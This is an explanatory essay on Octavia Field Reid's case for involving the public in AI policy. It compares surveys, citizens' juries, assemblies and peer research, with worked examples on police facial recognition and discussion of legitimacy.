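# Octavia Field Reid's arguments for public participation in AI policymaking

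## Who Octavia Field Reid is and what public participation means

Octavia Field Reid is a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London who argues that governments should involve the public in decisions about AI, as well as survey their opinions. Surveys tell officials what people think, but she argues that methods in which people study and discuss a question also show why. She also says that a policy made with their help has more legitimacy, meaning that the people it affects have better reason to accept it.

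Octavia Field Reid's fullest statement of her arguments in her own words is an article she wrote for officials, under the name Octavia Reeve, on Apolitical, an online learning platform for public servants. Much of it concerns officials' habits. She says government has a culture of relying on particular methods, especially large surveys, for an accurate picture of the public, and that policymakers who rely only on these methods miss studies that could explain the numbers.

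Field Reid's employer, the Institute, also holds the wider principle. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Institute in 2018 to study how data and AI affect society. Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia write in *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) that it was founded on the principle that nobody can legitimately take decisions about AI without the views and experiences of the people it affects most. Most of the texts that make this general case for participation have more than one author.

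### Career and writings

Octavia Field Reid was Associate Director for public participation and research practice at the Ada Lovelace Institute in December 2024, according to a biography on the Institute's website. She has master's degrees in digital media culture and in social research, and was at the time a doctoral candidate in science and technology studies at University College London, specialising in technology governance and corporate law. The University of Sheffield's film *Public Voices in AI*, which looks back on a programme that ended in March 2025, still credits her as an associate director at the Institute.

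The change of surname can mislead anyone searching for her work. Connected by Data's *Connected Conversation* (2024), a write-up of a May event, lists her as Octavia Reeve. By September, *DataConnect24* (Davies, 2024) names Octavia Field Reid as the chair of a conference panel. The Institute has since put her new name at the top of the 2023 review, but the acknowledgements still use Reeve.

Her case rests on four texts, and she is the sole author of only one of them.

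- *What do the public think about AI?* came out on 26 October 2023, six days before the UK government's AI Safety Summit opened. It reviews existing research on public attitudes and then sets out ways of involving people in decisions. Anna Colom and Roshni Modhvadia wrote it with her.
- The Apolitical article is hers alone. It has no date, but it describes the EU's AI Act as passing into law and mentions a recent hint from Sue Gray, then chief of staff to the Labour leader, about what "an incoming Labour government" might do. That points to the first months of 2024.
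- In March 2024 she spoke at an online event about the People's Panel on AI, a group of 11 members of the public who had followed the fringe events around the summit. The record is a paraphrase by the organiser, Connected by Data (2024), a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, so the wording may not be hers. She had also sat on the panel's advisory group.
- Field Reid and Modhvadia (2024), in *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship*, survey attempts to give people a say in how organisations manage data about them. The two authors describe their stance as neutral, which makes this December 2024 review the least like advocacy of the four.

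She was also co-investigator on Public Voices in AI, a research programme that ran from April 2024 to March 2025. UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, funded it with £850,000, according to the University of Sheffield's announcement. Sheffield's Digital Good Network led the work with University College London, Elgon Social Research, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the programme set aside up to £195,000 for participatory projects with groups that AI harms or that research on AI tends to miss. *Re-viewing evidence as call to action*, a set of slides by Oman and Cannizzaro, lists among the outputs a survey of 3,513 members of the public, a survey of 4,260 experts and a review of about 350 pieces of evidence. The team also published a guide to engaging people at different stages of AI development, a repository of earlier projects and a set of introductory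 slides, all available for reuse through RAi UK's *Public Voices in AI* page. Six members of the public advised the researchers in regular online meetings and, according to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* page, spent one meeting commenting on early design ideas from government officials. The Ada Lovelace Institute contributed a national survey and a community study, published as *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025).

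The same people appear repeatedly in this work. Reema Patel of Elgon and Jack Stilgoe of University College London, both on the programme's team, had commented on a draft of the 2023 review, and Patel wrote the foreword to the 2024 one. This overlap is ordinary in a small field, but it makes agreement among these sources weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### One question, six methods

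"Public participation" covers activities that have little in common except that they involve people who are neither officials nor experts. The differences are easiest to see when each activity is applied to the same question. Suppose a minister has to decide whether police may use live facial recognition, in which cameras scan the face of everyone who passes and compare it with a list of wanted people. Field Reid uses facial recognition in public spaces as an example, and says it needs different consideration from, for example, robots that look after people in care homes. The results described below are invented, except those from named projects, which are real.

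A **public attitudes survey** puts mostly closed questions to a sample that mirrors the population. A few thousand people would each spend some minutes answering questions about whether they think the technology is beneficial, how concerned they are, and whether they would be more comfortable if a law governed it. The minister would receive percentages, broken down by age, region or education, and a trend line if someone repeated the survey. The minister often has to work out what the percentages mean. Field Reid and colleagues report that in a real survey of the British public in 2023, people with degrees and people who felt better informed about technology were less likely to think facial recognition beneficial. That should worry a minister who had hoped to win people over by explaining the cameras, but the figures do not show why the people who felt better informed were more doubtful.

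In a **public consultation**, the government publishes a proposal and anyone may reply. This takes the most effort from participants, who have to hear about it, read a policy document and write a response. Police forces would reply, as would the firms that sell the cameras, the groups that campaign against them and a few citizens with strong views. The minister would get detailed objections, some of them expert and legally important. The minister would also get a count of replies for and against, but it wouldn't measure public opinion across the country because the respondents chose themselves.

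A **focus group** brings perhaps six to ten people together with a moderator for an hour or two. They need no preparation and do not have to agree. One participant might accept the cameras at an airport but object to them outside a mosque, while another might say that the police already know where to find the people they want. The minister would get a report on the range of views and the reasoning behind them, including the trade-offs people make when pressed, but no estimate of how many people in the country hold each view. The participants would also have little chance to learn about the issue, so they would give the reasons they already had.

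The next two methods are forms of **deliberation**, in which people hear evidence, discuss it with one another and reach reasoned conclusions. They do this in a *mini-public*, a small group that reflects the diversity of the population. Organisers usually pick its members by *sortition*, a lottery adjusted so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity.

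A **citizens' jury** has between a dozen and a few dozen members. A jury on live facial recognition might sit for several days and question a police commander, an engineer who can explain error rates, a civil liberties lawyer and someone the system had wrongly identified. That is a lot to ask of people with jobs and children. The jury might tell the minister that police can use the system to find suspects in violent crime, if a judge approves the watchlist and the police delete every other face at once, but not at political demonstrations. It would also give its reasons, so a minister who wanted to drop a condition would know what it was meant to prevent.

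A **citizens' assembly** works in the same way but is larger and longer, often with 50 to 150 people meeting over several weekends. It can consider several related questions, such as those raised by a whole law on biometrics (technologies that identify people by their bodies). It usually ends in votes, so the minister would see which recommendations had nearly unanimous support and which divided the members. The nearest real case, the Citizens' Biometrics Council, falls between a jury and an assembly. The Ada Lovelace Institute convened it in 2020, and its 50 members of the public worked out which uses of biometrics they found acceptable. They made 30 recommendations, according to the Institute's *Public Participation & Research* page. One juror drew the kind of distinction that deliberation can bring out, between using biometrics to get your own money from a bank, which was uncontroversial,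 and police using them to pick you out in the street, which was another matter.

In **peer research**, members of a community help to design and carry out a study of that community. For *Making good*, the Ada Lovelace Institute worked with community researchers in Belfast, Southampton and the London borough of Lambeth. According to the Institute's *Public voices in AI* page, the project began with what people there wanted for their communities and brought in AI afterwards. A similar study of police cameras might start by asking neighbours what makes them feel safe. The minister would then hear from people whom the other methods often miss. They might say that street lighting or the conduct of officers matters more than cameras, which is more useful to know before drafting a law than afterwards. The method demands a lot of the peer researchers, who need training, time and pay, and its findings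 are specific to the places where they worked. The 2023 review found only one study of this kind.

### Arnstein's ladder and the spectrum of participation

All six methods let people speak, but how far people can affect the outcome is a separate question. The usual starting point for answering it is "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", a 1969 article by Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen involvement in the US federal government. Arnstein took her examples from federal programmes on urban renewal, poverty and run-down cities, and arranged them on a ladder of eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to manage the people who attend. She grouped the next three (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism, because citizens may speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Citizens hold some of the power to decide only on the top three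 rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. In the foreword to the review by Field Reid and Modhvadia, Patel puts Arnstein's test simply, saying that participation is worth something if it shifts power and strengthens the voices of marginalised people.

Later practitioners turned the ladder into a five-step spectrum, and the International Association for Public Participation, their professional body, maintains the best-known version. Each step comes with a promise from the organisation in charge to the people it involves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021) adapted the idea to the management of data, and the 2023 review builds on that adaptation. Applied to the police cameras, the steps look roughly like this:

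| Step | The promise | Live facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | We will keep you informed | The government publishes where and when police will use the cameras |
| Consult | We will listen and give you feedback | It asks for views on draft rules and publishes a response |
| Involve | We will work with you so that the result directly reflects your concerns | Officials redraft the rules around a jury's conditions |
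| Collaborate | We will build your advice into the decision as far as we can | Officials and jury members write the rules together |
| Empower | We will act in line with what you decide | The minister undertakes in advance to follow an assembly's vote |

The top step, empowerment, means something different when applied to policing rather than data. In the 2021 framework, empowered people make decisions about their own data. But nobody can decide only for themselves whether a camera scans the high street, so an empowered assembly would be deciding for millions of people who were not in it.

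Field Reid and colleagues place surveys at "consult", along with focus groups and interviews, even when the conversation is rich. They place citizens' juries, citizens' assemblies and co-designed research (which includes peer research) anywhere from "involve" to "empower", depending on whether decision-makers build the exercise into their process and act on the results. The review's table doesn't list open public consultations, but they belong at "consult", as their name indicates. In the Apolitical article, Reeve says that active participation has to mean more than contributing to these consultations.

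The spectrum keeps Arnstein's order but leaves out most of her scorn. Arnstein listed attitude surveys among the usual methods of consultation, which she classed as tokenism. The 2023 review is more favourable to surveys because they show how widely people hold a view. The spectrum also has no step for manipulation, but the review discusses that idea as "participation washing", which means involving the public for show when decision-makers have already decided or will ignore them.

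The review uses a single scale for two separate things, how carefully people think and how much their conclusions count. It places juries and assemblies at "involve" or higher, but by its own condition, a minister who shelves a jury's report has only consulted the jury. Conversely, a minister could promise to abide by the result of a survey, which would give the respondents real power over a question they had considered for two minutes. The March 2024 remarks also combine thinking and influence, at least in the paraphrase by Connected by Data. They describe deliberation as "high power" and surveys as "low power" because deliberation includes conversation, evidence and the chance to revise one's view, all of which happen before a minister reads the conclusions.

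The Citizens' Biometrics Council shows how hard it can be to assign a real exercise to one level of participation. The research institute that convened it could not promise what the police or Parliament would do. The first round produced 30 recommendations that nobody had a duty to answer, so it is hard to place above "consult". In November 2022, members met again to comment on guidance being prepared by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. According to the Apolitical article, the regulator took account of the Council's evidence in developing that guidance, so "involve" seems a fair description of the second round.

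## Surveys and deliberation: what each can tell policymakers

Field Reid, writing as Reeve, says surveys provide "broad-brush evidence" about what large groups of people think. She does not want governments to give them up, but she objects to policymakers who rely on them alone.

### Field Reid's argument

A survey shows how widely people hold a view, but it is a poor way to find out why. Field Reid and colleagues give an example about recruitment. In a national survey, 64% of the British public worried that employers would rely too heavily on AI and too little on professional judgement, but the figure does not show what they thought would go wrong. In workshops in the United States, one participant said it was unfair to work and plan for something and then be set back by an algorithm outside your control. A minister who had seen only the survey figure might require a manager to approve each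 rejection, whereas the participant's complaint points towards a right to appeal.

Survey answers are also quick. The three authors call them immediate attitudes, which depend on public debate, social norms and how much each person knows, which is often very little. The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey *How do people feel about AI?*, run with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024, included questions about using AI to assess claims for welfare benefits. Only 18% of respondents had heard of this use before the survey, yet 59% said it concerned them and 47% thought it beneficial.

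Field Reid also argues that a survey that represents the whole population may include too few people from a small group to show what that group thinks. Writing as Reeve, she asks whether a survey could show the views of Scottish children, or of Black women in different parts of the UK. These gaps matter more for AI than for many subjects because some AI systems make more mistakes about the people surveys miss.

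Deliberation is her remedy for the first two problems, because it gives people time to learn about a question and to explain their reasons.

Octavia Field Reid contrasted "high power" deliberation with "low power" surveys at a March 2024 event, according to the write-up by the organiser, Connected by Data, which is the only surviving record of the contrast. The write-up describes the insight from surveys as "more one dimensional", but it also reports her saying that large surveys have their place and that policymakers should blend the two methods. She recommends deliberation for complex issues that force a choice between options, which is a narrower claim than "high power" suggests.

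### What the 2023 review compared

The review provides the evidence for this argument. The reviewers searched for studies by keyword, added research by their own institute and by professional contacts, and kept what met their quality standards. That left 14 survey studies, nine deliberative processes, six studies based on interviews or focus groups, and one peer research study. Most came from the UK, and most of the rest from other English-speaking countries. The oldest dated from 2014. The reviewers state that their rapid review is neither comprehensive nor systematic.

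When the authors compare the methods, they credit interviews and focus groups, as well as deliberation, with showing the reasons behind people's views. That weakens one part of Field Reid's case. If a minister only wants to know why people object to something, a focus group can show that in an evening, for far less money than a citizens' jury. Deliberation can also show the judgement people reach after learning about the subject and hearing from those who disagree.

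The authors also suggest that more deliberative studies may be needed, because there are few compared with surveys. This is weak evidence, since the count only shows what researchers had done by 2023, and there may be fewer deliberative studies simply because they take longer and cost more.

### The case for surveys

The best argument for surveys is that a government answers to the whole country, and a well-drawn sample is the only practical way to estimate what the whole country thinks. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* hold some view, the usual 95% margin of error is

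1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly. In a survey of 4,000 people it is then about 1.5 percentage points, so a result of 50% means that national support is probably between 48.5% and 51.5%. (Real surveys do slightly worse, because researchers have to weight the answers to correct for people who did not reply.)

The same formula supports Field Reid's point about minority groups. A group that makes up 3% of the population would supply about 120 of the 4,000 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for that group. If half of those respondents opposed a policy, true opposition in the group could be from 41% to 59%. Dividing the 120 people by sex or region would make the margins too wide to report much.

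But a jury is much worse at this kind of measurement. Suppose 11 jurors, the number on the People's Panel on AI, vote 7 to 4 for a proposal. Even if they were a random sample of the country, that result would be consistent with national support anywhere from about 31% to 89%, so it would not show which side had the majority. A plain lottery for 11 seats would also have a 72% chance of leaving out any given group that makes up 3% of the population. Organisers can reserve a seat for the group, but then one person has to represent everyone in it.

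Surveys also cost little per person reached, and researchers can repeat them. The share of people concerned about the use of AI to assess welfare claims was 44% in the winter of 2022–23 and 59% two years later. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that the samples differed, so this indicates a trend but does not prove one. Comparing two juries would not give even that indication, because a change in the verdict might come from different members, different witnesses or one persuasive speaker.

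However, misleading questions can bias even a survey with a good sample. *What does the public think about AI*, an overview by the research organisation GovAI, warns that results depend heavily on how researchers frame the questions, as well as on sampling and timing.

Field Reid, writing as Reeve, concedes that participatory methods "don't aspire to be statistically representative". They offer a range of perspectives and a chance to reflect instead. I think the concession is right, but it limits what a minister can learn from a jury. In the police camera example, if one juror notices that a person wrongly stopped would have no way to complain, the minister can check whether that is true, however many jurors raised it. But when jurors say how much privacy they would give up for safety, the minister needs to know how many people agree, and 11 jurors are too few to show that.

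### Larger samples of smaller groups

Researchers can fix part of the sampling problem by asking more people from the groups that surveys usually miss. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the first of two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, described 17 uses of AI to people in Britain and asked about each. It had too few Black and Asian respondents to represent their views well, according to the 2023 review.

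For the second survey, held in October and November 2024, the team considered nine survey companies and chose the one best able to reach minorities. They invited 5,650 people from a standing panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random, and 3,513 took part, 222 of them by telephone. They deliberately over-recruited people on low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people, then weighted the answers to match the UK population.

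The survey included 433 Asian and 198 Black respondents, with margins of error of roughly 5 and 7 points. These samples were large enough to show that concern about facial recognition in policing was higher among Asian respondents (52%) and Black respondents (57%) than among the public as a whole (39%).

The team wanted at least 380 people from each group, but the panel had only 353 Black members. The team invited all of them, and 198 responded. It also cut the list of technologies from 17 to eight so that it could put every question to every respondent and keep the samples large. The survey cannot address either of Field Reid's own examples, because it covered only adults and had too few Black respondents to compare Black women in different parts of the country. Peer research may be a better way to learn about such groups, though it cannot supply the percentages either.

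### What deliberation adds when the methods agree

The 2023 review found the same main attitudes across different research methods. People liked AI in science and some parts of healthcare, worried about its use in decisions such as welfare eligibility, wanted protection for their rights and favoured regulation. This agreement counts against the view that surveys mislead, although the studies were not wholly independent, since the Ada Lovelace Institute had produced several of the deliberative ones as well as a major survey. If the finding is right, a government can learn that the public wants AI regulated without holding a citizens' assembly.

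Deliberation can show what sort of regulation people have in mind. In the first Ada–Turing survey, 62% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council asked specifically for one independent body to bring together the many regulators, with penalties proportionate to the offence. A jury on the use of data in pandemics wanted members of the public on the regulator. An official could put those proposals to a national sample to find out how many people agree, which is a good reason to use both methods.

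Sometimes the extra detail changes the meaning of a survey result. When respondents to the first Ada–Turing survey had to weigh accuracy against explanation, most preferred a decision that someone could explain or one that humans made, even if it was somewhat less accurate. Other studies in the review found that this preference depends on how serious the consequences are, whether people would get another chance, and whether an explanation would help them do anything about the result. A law that always put explanation first would therefore be consistent with the survey but wrong for some of these cases.

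Surveys can partly explain the attitudes they measure. In 2024, researchers asked people to identify particular benefits and concerns for each technology, and 54% worried that facial recognition would lead to false accusations. But respondents could not question an engineer about how often that happens. The researchers also say they had no room to explore why people rejected chatbots for some tasks, such as job applications.

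### Polls before and after discussion

Deliberative polling combines surveys with deliberation. Organisers recruit a sample large enough to analyse statistically, poll its members, let them discuss the subject and put questions to experts, then poll them again. James Fishkin, who developed the method, directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

In October 2023 the lab ran a Community Forum on AI chatbots with Meta. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met by video in 166 small groups. Their topics included whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships. Each country also had a separate control group, which helps researchers distinguish the effect of the discussion from that of current news.

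Participants became more positive about AI, especially those who had known little about it, and the views of users and non-users moved closer together. The shift may have been small. Among the 393 American participants, 49.8% thought AI had a positive impact beforehand and "over 50 percent" did afterwards, according to an unofficial copy of an NBC News story, *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* (nbcnews2026.pages.dev). The lab's leaders also helped to write the full results, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), and Meta sells AI products, so neither partner was a disinterested judge of the exercise.

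Nesta, a British innovation charity, has tried something similar on particular tools. The first was Consult, which the government's AI incubator built to sort replies to public consultations into themes. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* draws on 144 people who met in 18 small groups in May and June 2025. Afterwards, 60% were positive about the tool, according to *AI Social Readiness*, an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects. The entry also reports increases of 12% in comfort with AI in public services, 11% in trust that the public sector would use it responsibly and 16% in the belief that such uses would benefit society. With 144 people, the margin of error on the 60% is about 8 points. The participants' recommendations may have been more useful than the score. They asked the developers to test alternatives to the model they were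 using, measure the environmental impact and protect the tool against manipulation. The developers accepted all the recommendations.

Nesta's second panel considered Magic Notes, which transcribes and summarises meetings for social workers. Nesta brought together 137 people in 18 workshops of about three and a half hours each. After discussion, 74% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025).

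That 74% is not directly comparable with the much less favourable poll results Kathy Peach of Nesta reports in *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision*, because the poll concerned public-sector AI in general and the panel discussed one tool for taking notes. In the poll, 41% of the public saw AI in the public sector as "dangerous or unproven" and only 29% saw it as transformative. Naming a specific tool can change people's answers without any deliberation. In the 2024 Ada–Turing survey, 86% thought AI beneficial for assessing cancer risk and only 36% said the same of mental health chatbots. The increases among the Consult participants are better evidence that discussion changed minds, because they come from questions about public services more generally.

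All three exercises made people more favourable to AI, but learning about a technology does not always have that effect. Field Reid and colleagues cite surveys in which better-informed people were more worried about some uses. The result depends largely on what participants learn and who chooses it, so a minister who receives a panel's verdict should ask to see the briefing materials and the list of speakers.

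### Why open consultations are different

Consult processes replies to open consultations. Anyone can reply to these, and a computer program can reply thousands of times, a problem that properly sampled surveys and juries don't have.

From October to December 2023 the UK government asked for views on smoking and youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. It received 118,756 replies and rejected 90,835 of them, or 76%, as the work of bots. The health department published these figures in January 2024 in the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). It explained that the rejected replies did not follow the path of someone filling in the form by hand. Many were duplicates, and they arrived in rapid succession from a small number of internet addresses. The figures returned to the news in October 2026 with the University of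 Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026).

In their 2026 study, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore calculated how the bots would have changed the result. With every reply included, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on the study. Without the bots, 79.6% supported the restrictions. The department withheld the technical data, so the researchers could not check its classification. They also could not tell who had sent the replies. Press coverage called the senders AI bots, but the study does not identify the technology. The bots had only ticked boxes, so they distorted the count but not the written comments.

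This is a good reason not to treat a consultation as a vote, but it is a weak objection to surveys like the Ada–Turing one, where researchers decide whom to invite. It applies more to online surveys with an open link. *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses*, a study of a survey for people with long COVID, describes thousands of suspect replies that arrived before the team closed the link, less than a day after the trouble began.

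Even the 27,921 replies that the health department accepted were not representative of the country. People aged 35 to 54 sent 48% of the individual replies but make up 26% of the population, and people aged 75 or over sent 2.4% but make up 8.7%.

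## Does public participation make AI policy more legitimate?

Field Reid argues for public participation on grounds of legitimacy as well as better information. She holds that a decision about AI lacks legitimacy if officials make it without the people it affects, because those people then have less reason to accept it. If she is right, officials would have a reason to convene a citizens' jury even if they already had perfect survey data.

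### The argument in steps

Field Reid does not set this argument out formally. A reader has to assemble it from the Apolitical article and the 2023 review. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems affect people unequally, and some groups bear more of the errors and surveillance than others.
2. Officials often hear least from the people whom AI affects most.
3. Officials who lack good evidence fall back on what Reeve calls an "unrepresentative, subjective sense of public opinion".
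4. People in Britain already have little trust in government.
5. People have good reason to accept a decision only if whoever made it took account of their views and experience.
6. So decisions about AI made without the public lack legitimacy.

To illustrate the first step, Field Reid and colleagues quote a young Black member of the Citizens' Biometrics Council, who said that people like him get stopped for no reason and asked whether the technology would incorporate the same stigma. For the fourth step, Reeve cites a 2023 government survey that put trust in the government's data practices at 41%. A later Nesta survey asked a different question, but there was little sign of improvement by December 2025, when it found that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, according to Think Digital Partners.

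The argument depends most on step 5, which is also the least explicit step. Without it, the earlier steps show only that officials may decide badly or unfairly and that people may not believe them.

The argument also conflates three claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that people are owed a say in decisions that affect them, even if they tell officials nothing new. This is a moral claim, so no experiment could settle it. The second is that participation improves policy, because people know things about their own lives that officials do not. The third is that participation makes people trust policy more, which researchers could test by asking people who did not take part.

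Each of these claims can hold without the others. An advertising campaign could raise trust in police cameras without giving anyone a say. A jury could improve the rules for the cameras without the rest of the country hearing about it. People could also get the say they are owed and use it to choose a worse rule.

*Listening to the public* (2023), published by Field Reid's employer, the Ada Lovelace Institute, lists legitimacy, accountability and evidence as separate benefits of participation, and ranks evidence as the most significant. Aidan Peppin was the lead author and Field Reid wrote the foreword. The paper presents the point about legitimacy as a question: how can an organisation claim to act in the public's interest if it does not engage with people's perspectives or values? This is a reason not to ignore the public, but a good survey also engages with people's perspectives, so the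 case for deliberation needs a further argument.

### Participation has to be able to change the decision

Field Reid and colleagues support public participation only if it can change the decision; otherwise, they consider it "participation washing". They concede that deliberative processes sometimes fail, and one reason they give is that governments are not committed to carrying out the recommendations.

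The condition is reasonable on any of the three claims. People hardly have a say if they cannot change anything, advice cannot improve a policy if it goes unused, and people who learn that their participation made no difference may trust the government less. The condition requires that officials would have decided differently if participants had given them good enough reasons, but not that officials obey participants.

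But outsiders can rarely check this, because a minister who follows a jury's advice may have been planning to do the same thing anyway.

### What the Citizens' Biometrics Council changed

The Citizens' Biometrics Council is the best-documented British case that Field Reid cites. The Ada Lovelace Institute ran it from February to October 2020. The Institute was not a neutral host, because it had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019. However, it hired one outside firm to help design and run the workshops and another to evaluate them.

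A market research agency recruited the members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council from around Bristol and Manchester (Peppin, 2021). The agency chose people to fit criteria such as age, ethnicity, disability and attitudes to data, rather than by lottery. The members spent 60 hours in workshops and heard from police strategists, technology developers, regulators and campaigners. The project also sought the views of people whom officials usually miss, through three further groups of seven to twelve people each that advised on the concerns of ethnic minorities, disabled people and LGBTQI+ people.

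The members did not have to agree. Small groups wrote the recommendations, and some recommendations conflict, so no regulator could have adopted them all. One group wanted 99% accuracy for police uses and at least 95% for others, while another wanted 100%.

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, 32 of the original 50 members volunteered for the second round within two days of being invited. In November 2022, 30 members met the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in three online workshops totalling just over five hours. They mostly welcomed the regulator's plans for guidance, but 25 of the 29 who answered thought binding rules were more important, and one called the regulator "pretty toothless".

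The ICO then opened its draft to public comment for nine weeks and received 49 replies. According to the ICO, 31 came from employers, suppliers of biometric systems and trade bodies, and three came from private individuals. Without the Council, ordinary people would barely have taken part in the process, which is good evidence for Field Reid's second step.

The Council's effect is harder to judge. The table compares some of its recommendations with what followed, including the duties in the ICO's *Biometric data guidance* (2024).

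| What Council members wanted | What followed |
|---|---|
| A new law, with prison as a possible penalty | The ICO left changes in the law to Parliament |
| One independent body to oversee biometrics and license their use | The Ada Lovelace Institute was still calling for an independent regulator in May 2025 |
| A fair way to opt out | Organisations that rely on consent must offer a suitable alternative |
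| No racial bias, and accuracy of 95% to 100% | Organisations must prevent discrimination and should monitor error rates, but some error is unavoidable |
| Deletion of data when a customer leaves | Organisations must set clear periods for keeping data |

The Council cannot have created the duties in the last three rows, because the ICO uses "must" only for things the law already requires. It may have affected how the ICO explained them, and the ICO said the discussions helped in "framing what the law expects organisations to do". The ICO was more specific about the open consultation, matching comments to changes such as a new section on people's rights over their data. The influence of the consultation's 49 mostly commercial respondents is therefore easier to trace than the Council's.

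The ICO's *Biometric Recognition Guidance* (2024), whose stated aim was to give organisations certainty about their obligations, also excludes law enforcement, so it does not cover the police cameras that worried many Council members. Legislation has moved slowly. In February 2026, almost five years after Peppin published the recommendations, the ICO was still commenting on Home Office proposals in its *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026). Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK* reports that the Institute made much the same request about the independent regulator as the Council had.

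The Council therefore meets the 2023 review's condition only in part. The regulator listened to members on matters within its power, but the change they wanted most required Parliament to act. On trust, several members said the ICO's work reassured them. One of them also said their own mother had never heard of biometrics, and reassuring 30 people in a workshop does not reassure the millions who, like her, don't know about the technology.

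### Ireland and the Global Assembly

Field Reid and colleagues mention Ireland only briefly, as an example of deliberation that led to policy change, but the case matters for their argument because the assemblies' recommendations led to referendums. A Constitutional Convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it two years later. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 citizens and a chair then considered abortion, which politicians had avoided for years. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted favoured legal abortion without restriction as to reasons. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban.

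In both cases the whole electorate had the last word, and voters sometimes rejected proposals that came from an assembly. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, they rejected another Convention proposal, a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, by 73% to 27%. In March 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of a later assembly, although the government had changed the wording.

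This makes Ireland a strong case for assemblies followed by referendums, but less so for assemblies alone. Few AI decisions could follow the same path. The Irish constitution requires a referendum for any amendment, whereas rules on biometrics or welfare algorithms are ordinary law and guidance, which officials revise often.

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis had the opposite problem. In 2021, 100 people from around the world, chosen by lottery, met online and presented a declaration at the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow, but no government had agreed to act on it. The assembly's evaluators, whom Field Reid and colleagues quote, thought it had become "a potential player in global climate governance" but had trouble influencing institutions. The three authors still offer it as a precedent for a global assembly on AI, provided that the new assembly is linked to the bodies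 that make decisions. One such link would be a seat for citizens on a global governing body, which the People's Panel on AI requested, according to Davies (2023) in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*.

### The EU's advisory forum and Labour's hint

Reeve complains that the EU's AI Act does not guarantee the public a role in carrying it out. She was writing about Article 58a of the draft, which set up an advisory forum of businesses, civil society groups and other interested parties. The forum could form sub-groups that might include members of the public.

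Article 67 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, provides for the advisory forum, and Field Reid's complaint still holds. The European Commission appoints members from among stakeholders with recognised expertise in AI, so someone whose only relevant experience is being refused a loan by an algorithm may not be eligible. A defender of the Act could reply that charities and consumer groups can speak for that person, and that an elected parliament approved the arrangement.

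Reeve was more hopeful about Britain, where Sue Gray had hinted that a Labour government might use citizens' assemblies. Gray was thinking of subjects such as devolution and housebuilding, and Labour soon played the idea down. The party won the election in July 2024, and Gray left Downing Street that October. The UK still had no standing assembly on AI in June 2026, when the University of Edinburgh recommended one in *Governing the Future* (2026).

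### Elections, deference and experience

Some people would disagree with Field Reid and say that legitimacy comes from something other than public participation. The three positions below are the most serious alternatives, though their proponents don't respond to her by name.

The simplest objection is that an elected government already has a mandate. Every adult's vote counts equally, and voters can remove ministers who decide badly, but they cannot remove jurors. On this view, a minister may well want a jury's advice but does not need it to act legitimately, and giving the jury power to overrule the minister would make the decision less democratic.

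Field Reid can accept most of this, since she wants the public involved alongside policymakers, not in place of them. Her best answer is that a general election shows very little about what voters want on AI in particular. In *Great (public) expectations*, Imogen Parker (2025) of the Ada Lovelace Institute writes that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of a handful of AI companies, yet by December 2025 the government was choosing a lighter approach. Voters can punish Labour for that at the next election, but they will be voting on taxes and hospitals at the same time. The groups in Field Reid's second step are also often too small to swing an election, however badly a system harms them.

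The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a deeper objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). A mini-public starts out resembling the population, but its members' views may no longer match everyone else's after they deliberate. If the government adopts their conclusions, it asks other citizens to defer to people they did not choose and whose reasoning they did not follow. Those citizens lose their part in the decision, even if the policy is good. The changes of opinion in the Stanford and Nesta exercises are examples of the divergence that concerns her.

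Her argument is a problem for the 2023 review. A mini-public with no influence is participation washing, but the more influence it has, the more it bypasses everyone who did not take part. Reeve's phrase "empowerment of people in decision-making" is open to this objection, because only some of the people would have the power.

Lafont would keep mini-publics but use them to challenge majority opinion, or to alert the public to questions it has neglected, so that the wider debate improves. Field Reid could move towards that position without giving up much. The review cites Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, where a permanent citizens' council chooses topics for assemblies selected by lottery. The regional parliament has to discuss the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them. The assemblies can therefore influence decisions that elected politicians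 still make, and everyone else can read the reasons and disagree.

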